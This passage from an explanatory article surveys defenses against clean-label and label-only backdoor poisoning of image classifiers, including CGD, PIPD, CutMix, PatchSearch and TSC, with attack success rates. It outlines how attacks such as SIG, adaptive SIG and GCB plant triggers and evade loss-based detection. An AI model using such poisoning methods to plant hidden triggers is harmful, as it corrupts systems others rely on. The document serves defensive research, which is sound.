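Xu and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that is clearly clean-label. It targets CGD, which treats the images with the lowest losses as suspect. The attacker adds SIG's stripes to 5% of the training set, but only in random patches and at a random opacity for each image, based on the idea behind Adaptive-Blend. The varied pattern is harder to learn, which should raise the poisoned images' losses enough that CGD doesn't suspect them.

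The same change could lead DBD to discard the poisoned samples' labels, but the model would probably still guess "bird" for a striped but otherwise clear photo of a bird.

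## Which defenses stop clean-label backdoors, and what do they require?

A bird photo with a trigger and the label "bird" passes any test of whether an image fits its label. A defender therefore needs a different signal, such as how quickly a network fits the image, which parts of the network respond to it, or what happens when a piece of it appears in another picture. Unlike DBD, some defenses also need a model or clean images from outside.

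### CLIP for false labels, early loss for correct ones

CGD uses two signals because neither catches every kind of poison. Xu and colleagues train an ordinary network on the suspect data and compute each image's loss after epoch 5. They compute the same loss with CLIP, which can classify images without further training by comparing them with the names of the classes. Each image then has two ranks between 0 (lowest loss in the dataset) and 1 (highest), and CGD applies this rule:

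$$\text{flag if } R_{\text{CLIP}} > 0.9 \text{ or } R_{\text{network}} < 0.1,$$
$$\text{trust if } R_{\text{CLIP}} \le 0.8 \text{ and } R_{\text{network}} \ge 0.2.$$

A triggered truck labeled "bird" has a high CLIP loss because CLIP recognizes a truck. A triggered bird has a low CLIP loss, but a network that has already learned the trigger fits this image better than almost any clean one. CGD retrains only on images that meet at least one of the conditions.

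It then fine-tunes the same network with three losses. Cross-entropy on the trusted images preserves accuracy, and negative cross-entropy on the flagged images makes the network less confident in their labels. A distillation loss brings the network's predictions for the flagged images closer to CLIP's.

The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons (10% of the target class, 1% of the training set) and 2,500 poisons (50% and 5%):

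| Attack | 500 poisons, no defense | 500 poisons, CGD | 2,500 poisons, no defense | 2,500 poisons, CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 68.3% | 2.8% | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| SIG | 80.4% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| CTRL | 55.3% | 4.6% | 95.9% | 0.1% |

With 2,500 poisons, the defense lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The adaptive version of SIG, with its random patches and opacity, did little better, reaching 1.0% to 2.4%. Many of its poisons escaped the split, but Xu and colleagues found that these contained only faint traces of the trigger.

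CGD doesn't always restore full clean accuracy, though. When the attacker poisoned the whole target class with SIG or the label-consistent attack, CGD removed the backdoor but left clean accuracy at about 84%. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, CGD cut the average ASR of clean-label attacks from 85.5% to 2.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.7%.

Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the split. If each of $n$ clean-label poisons has a chance of at least $1-\alpha$ of ranking among the 10% of images with the lowest loss, then

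$$\Pr[\text{share of poisons found} < 1-\alpha-\varepsilon] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 2,500 poisons and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the right-hand side is about 1%. The proof assumes that the network computing the losses did not train on the images it ranks, which isn't true of CGD. It also assumes the low losses, which an attacker would try to prevent.

### How good does CLIP have to be?

Against clean-label attacks, CLIP helps more with retraining the network than with finding the poisons. When Xu and colleagues removed the distillation loss and kept the other two losses, clean-label attacks still succeeded 93.8% of the time on average. It's unclear why CLIP's predictions help so much, since CLIP should also classify a triggered bird as a bird. Perhaps CLIP is less certain than the backdoored network, so training the network to imitate it removes the extra confidence the trigger adds.

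A defense that uses CLIP can stop backdoors even when CLIP is inaccurate. Xu and colleagues added random noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy was 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at or below 5% for all the attacks they tested, although clean accuracy fell along with CLIP's accuracy.

Another experiment tested CGD against Blend, BPP and CTRL on 17 datasets. CTRL's ASR never exceeded 9.7%. The one clear failure was against BPP on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, where the ASR was 100%. CLIP's accuracy on SVHN was 13.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Using a version of CLIP with 38.8% accuracy reduced the ASR to 2.6%. On medical images with two classes, BPP's ASR was 69.5% with standard CLIP and 6.1% with a version trained on medical data. A defender with specialized images may therefore need a specialized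 model.

A public model could itself contain a backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested CGD with backdoored CLIP models. They tried a different trigger from the poisoned dataset's, the same trigger with a different target class, and the same trigger with the same target class. After CGD, neither CLIP's trigger nor the dataset's had an ASR above 0.6%. All three tests used the BadNets trigger, which the suspect network learns quickly, so the poisons' low loss exposes them even if CLIP is fooled. A trigger that the network learns slowly would be a harder test.

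### Why early loss misses attacks that change only labels

The same five researchers created GCB, a label-only attack that exploits reliance on early loss (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*). The attack starts with a feature that already varies within each class, such as background color. A generator learns to make two versions of an image, with and without the feature, and a second network learns to tell them apart. The second network then scores the real training images, and the attacker relabels those outside the target class that show the feature most strongly.

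At test time, the generator adds the feature to any image the attacker chooses. Relabeling 0.1% of the images outside the target class (45 images on CIFAR-10) gave an attack success rate of 98.5%.

ABL fails against GCB because the poisoned training images keep a high loss while the backdoor forms. These images contain a natural and often weak version of the trigger, while the test images contain a version made by the generator. A network responded to the generated trigger almost every time after four epochs, but it took longer to learn the false labels of the poisoned images. A defense that isolates the images with the lowest loss therefore gets mostly clean ones, and unlearning them lowers accuracy without removing the backdoor.

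When Xu and colleagues split the data with only one of CGD's two signals, the average ASR depended strongly on the type of attack:

| Signal used to split the data | Clean-label attacks | Label-only attacks | BadNets and Blend | Other dirty-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 46.4% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Early loss only | 1.3% | 38.7% | 1.0% | 57.7% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

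CLIP detects the relabeled trucks, however slowly the network learns them, because they still look like trucks and don't match their new labels. It misses correctly labeled poisons because their images match their labels, but early loss detects those.

The GCB paper also weakens the case for using early loss against clean-label attacks. In its test of ABL against SIG, the ASR was 50.1% and clean accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 0.4% and 88.2% in the CGD paper. The two papers report identical figures for ASD against SIG, so they probably used the same attack but different settings for ABL.

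### Splitting without CLIP or clean images

*Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* (BSD; Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) looks for poisoned images using both their content and statistics of their loss, and it needs no clean seed images. It judges content with open-set recognition, a technique for deciding whether an image belongs to any class the model knows. BSD beat earlier defenses by more than 20% on a score that combines the fall in attack success rate with the loss of clean accuracy. We can infer little from that average about clean-label attacks in particular. A bird image with a trigger added still matches its "bird" label, so BSD probably has to rely on the loss to find it.

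*Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents ESTI, which adds a "trap" class to the network for images the defense flags as suspicious. The network then tends to put triggered images in the trap class instead of the attacker's target class. Once the defense has found the poisons, this step should work whether or not their original labels were correct.

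Progressive isolation of poisoned data (PIPD) looks inside the network. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, first train a network with ABL's loss. They take the 1% of images with the lowest loss as suspected poisons and the 20% with the highest loss as presumably clean. They then look for channels, the separate feature detectors in each layer, that respond much more strongly to a suspected poison than to the clean images. The score of channel $i$ is

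$$d_i = \max_{x \in \text{suspected}} f_i(x) - (\mu_i + 3\sigma_i),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the channel's response to image $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses to the clean set. If clean images average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and one suspected image reaches 6.0, the score is 3.5.

PIPD picks the highest-scoring channels in each layer, sums each image's responses in them, and splits the images into two groups by this sum. A triggered bird and a clean bird have the same label, but only the triggered one should strongly activate the trigger's channels. PIPD then adds the clean group to the clean set, which improves the estimates of $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the next round.

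The defense works better over several rounds. In a test with 20% of the training set poisoned, the first round wrongly flagged about 30% of the clean images on average, and this share fell in later rounds. The ASR of BadNets was still 99.81% when the defense stopped after one round, but fell to 0.54% after three.

In the last stage, PIPD trains on the clean group. For each flagged image, it raises the loss only while the network still predicts the image's given label. This avoids some of the drop in accuracy that continued unlearning causes.

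Chen and colleagues report that PIPD found every SIG and label-consistent poison without flagging a clean image, leaving attack success rates (ASRs) of 0.21% for SIG and 0.02% for the label-consistent attack. In the later comparison by Xu and colleagues, PIPD's ASR was 13.5% for SIG, 12.6% for CTRL and 3.7% for the label-consistent attack. Different test conditions may explain much of the gap, because SIG was evidently harder to stop in the later tests. With ASD as the defense, SIG's ASR was 0.58% in the tests by Chen and colleagues but 99.5% in the later ones. PIPD's 13.5% for SIG is far below the 93.9% without a defense, but it means that roughly one triggered image in seven is still classified as the target class.

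PIPD depends on its initial set of suspected poisons. Chen and colleagues replaced 80% of this set with clean images, and the defense still found at least 99.7% of the poisons in five attacks. They didn't test a set with no poisons, which could occur. In BackdoorBench's test of ABL with 2,500 label-consistent poisons, all 500 isolated images were clean. A poor initial set may also explain why label-only attacks succeed against PIPD, with attack success rates of 66.9% for FLIP and 87.7% for GCB.

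### Mixing images makes a small patch unreliable

CutMix needs no split. In Gao's tests, it stopped the label-consistent attack but none of the five dirty-label attacks. It also raised clean accuracy under the label-consistent attack from 94.4% to 96.1%.

CutMix can weaken a small trigger patch because it divides the label by area. Suppose part of a truck image covers the right-hand 60% of a triggered bird image. The new label is 40% "bird" and 60% "truck", but a patch in the upper left corner is still fully visible. In other mixtures, the same patch may appear with a label that is 90% "bird" or 10% "bird". The patch is therefore a poor predictor of how much of the label is "bird".

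By contrast, SIG's stripes cover the whole bird image, so in the same mixture they cover 40% of the picture, and 40% of the label is "bird". The two shares match in every mixture, so the stripes remain a reliable clue to the label. By this reasoning, CutMix should do worse against SIG and CTRL, but Gao didn't test it on either. Trigger size can't be the whole explanation, since CutMix failed against BadNets with the same small square.

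An experiment with label-free training helps show which part of the mixing matters. Tejankar and colleagues pasted a patch on half of the Rottweiler images in a set of 100 ImageNet classes (0.5% of the training set). They then varied what covered part of each image during training:

| What covers part of the image | ASR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5% |
| A piece of another image, with i-CutMix's mixed loss | 5.4% |
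| A piece of another image, with the ordinary loss | 2.1% |
| A black box | 26.9% |
| Random noise | 29.9% |

CutMix helped mainly by adding content from other images, since hiding part of the picture barely helped. Tejankar and colleagues think the added content forces the encoder to use the whole picture instead of one small region. The mixed loss raised clean accuracy from 71.4% to 75.6%, which may make the somewhat higher attack success rate acceptable.

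### Searching for the patch

PatchSearch, the main defense by Tejankar and colleagues, finds and deletes poisons without using labels. It works in five steps:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect images without labels, and divide their features into 1,000 clusters.
2. Take an image and find the small square that does most to place it in its cluster. PatchSearch does this with Grad-CAM, a method for locating the regions of an image that influence a prediction.
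3. Paste that square onto 1,000 other images and count how many move to the first image's cluster.
4. Score two images per cluster, drop the least suspicious quarter of the clusters, and repeat until none remain.
5. Train a classifier to recognize the 20 most suspicious squares, delete every image it flags, and train a new encoder on the rest.

The fourth step saves a lot of work, because PatchSearch scores only about 8,000 of the 127,000 images. The table shows the average ASR over ten target classes, alone and together with i-CutMix:

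| Encoder and poisoned share of the target class | No defense | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with MoCo-v3, 50% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Vision transformer with MoCo-v3, 100% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-18 with BYOL, 50% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

These poisons made up 0.5% or 1% of the training set. Roughly half of the deleted images were clean, but deleting them reduced accuracy only slightly because PatchSearch deleted fewer than 2,400 images on average. On a dataset with no poisons, it deleted about 6,000.

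PatchSearch requires an encoder that has learned the backdoor well. With a ResNet-18 trained by MoCo-v2, the attack success rate was 14.2%, and the backdoor was too weak for PatchSearch to find the poisoned images. Tejankar and colleagues used the vision transformer to clean the data, then trained the ResNet on what was left. A defender whose encoder has a weak backdoor may therefore need a second, more vulnerable encoder to find the poisoned images.

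PatchSearch also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object. It still worked when the attacker pasted five patches on each image, covering about a quarter of it. But PatchSearch would probably miss SIG and CTRL, because their triggers don't have one decisive region for Grad-CAM to find, and a small square copied to another image would carry only part of the pattern.

### Repairing a trained network with clean images

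A defender who has some clean images can try to remove a backdoor after the network has learned it. TSC, the method in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), does this with clean images equal to 5% of the training set and doesn't need to find any poisoned images.

Neurons in the same layer can trade places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. TSC uses this to make a copy of the network that gives the same outputs but has its weights in a very different order. It then trains a curve of networks between the original weights $\theta_A$ and the reordered weights $\theta_B$:

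$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\theta_{AB} + t^2\theta_B.$$

Only $\theta_{AB}$ changes during this training, and only clean images influence it. Networks near the middle of the curve therefore learn to classify clean images, but nothing in the training pushes them to preserve the backdoor. TSC takes the network at $t = 0.4$, reorders its neurons to match the original again, and trains a second curve to recover accuracy. It runs three rounds of both steps.

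On CIFAR-10, this cut the label-consistent attack's ASR from 98.33% to 2.38% with 5% of the training set poisoned (50% of the target class). It also cut the ASR of Narcissus, which had defeated both DBD and ASD, from 82.87% to 7.88% with 1% of the training set poisoned (10% of the target class). Clean accuracy fell by about three points in both tests. Peng and colleagues count a defense as successful if the ASR is below 15%, but 7.88% is still well above what ordinary errors would produce.

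The number of clean images can greatly affect how well a defense works. Xu and colleagues tested mode connectivity repair, an older method that also trains a curve but doesn't reorder the neurons. With 5% clean data, it failed against all three clean-label attacks in their tests. They then gave it the images that CGD trusted, about 70% of the poisoned dataset, and the ASR fell from 100% to 1.4% for the label-consistent attack, from 93.9% to 13.2% for SIG, and from 99.3% to 2.5% for CTRL. When CGD split only a tenth of the dataset, all three ASRs were above 97%.

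### Costs and gaps

The running times for CGD and PIPD come from the same CIFAR-10 comparison, in which DBD took 7.5 hours. The figure for TSC is calculated from its settings.

| Defense | What the defender needs | Computation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGD | A CLIP-type model that can recognize the classes at least roughly | 19 minutes, including 17 for ordinary training | Some dirty-label attacks when CLIP is close to guessing |
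| PIPD | No outside data or model, but it assumes that the dataset contains poisons | 46 minutes | Label-only attacks |
| CutMix | Nothing extra | One ordinary training run | Most dirty-label attacks; untested here on SIG and CTRL |
| PatchSearch | An encoder that has learned the backdoor well | Two encoder training runs and a search | Triggers that aren't small patches |
| TSC | Clean images equal to 5% of the training set | After training, the equivalent of at least 60 epochs on all of CIFAR-10 | About three points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

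TR, the 2026 defense with a removable shortcut, is another option that needs no outside data.
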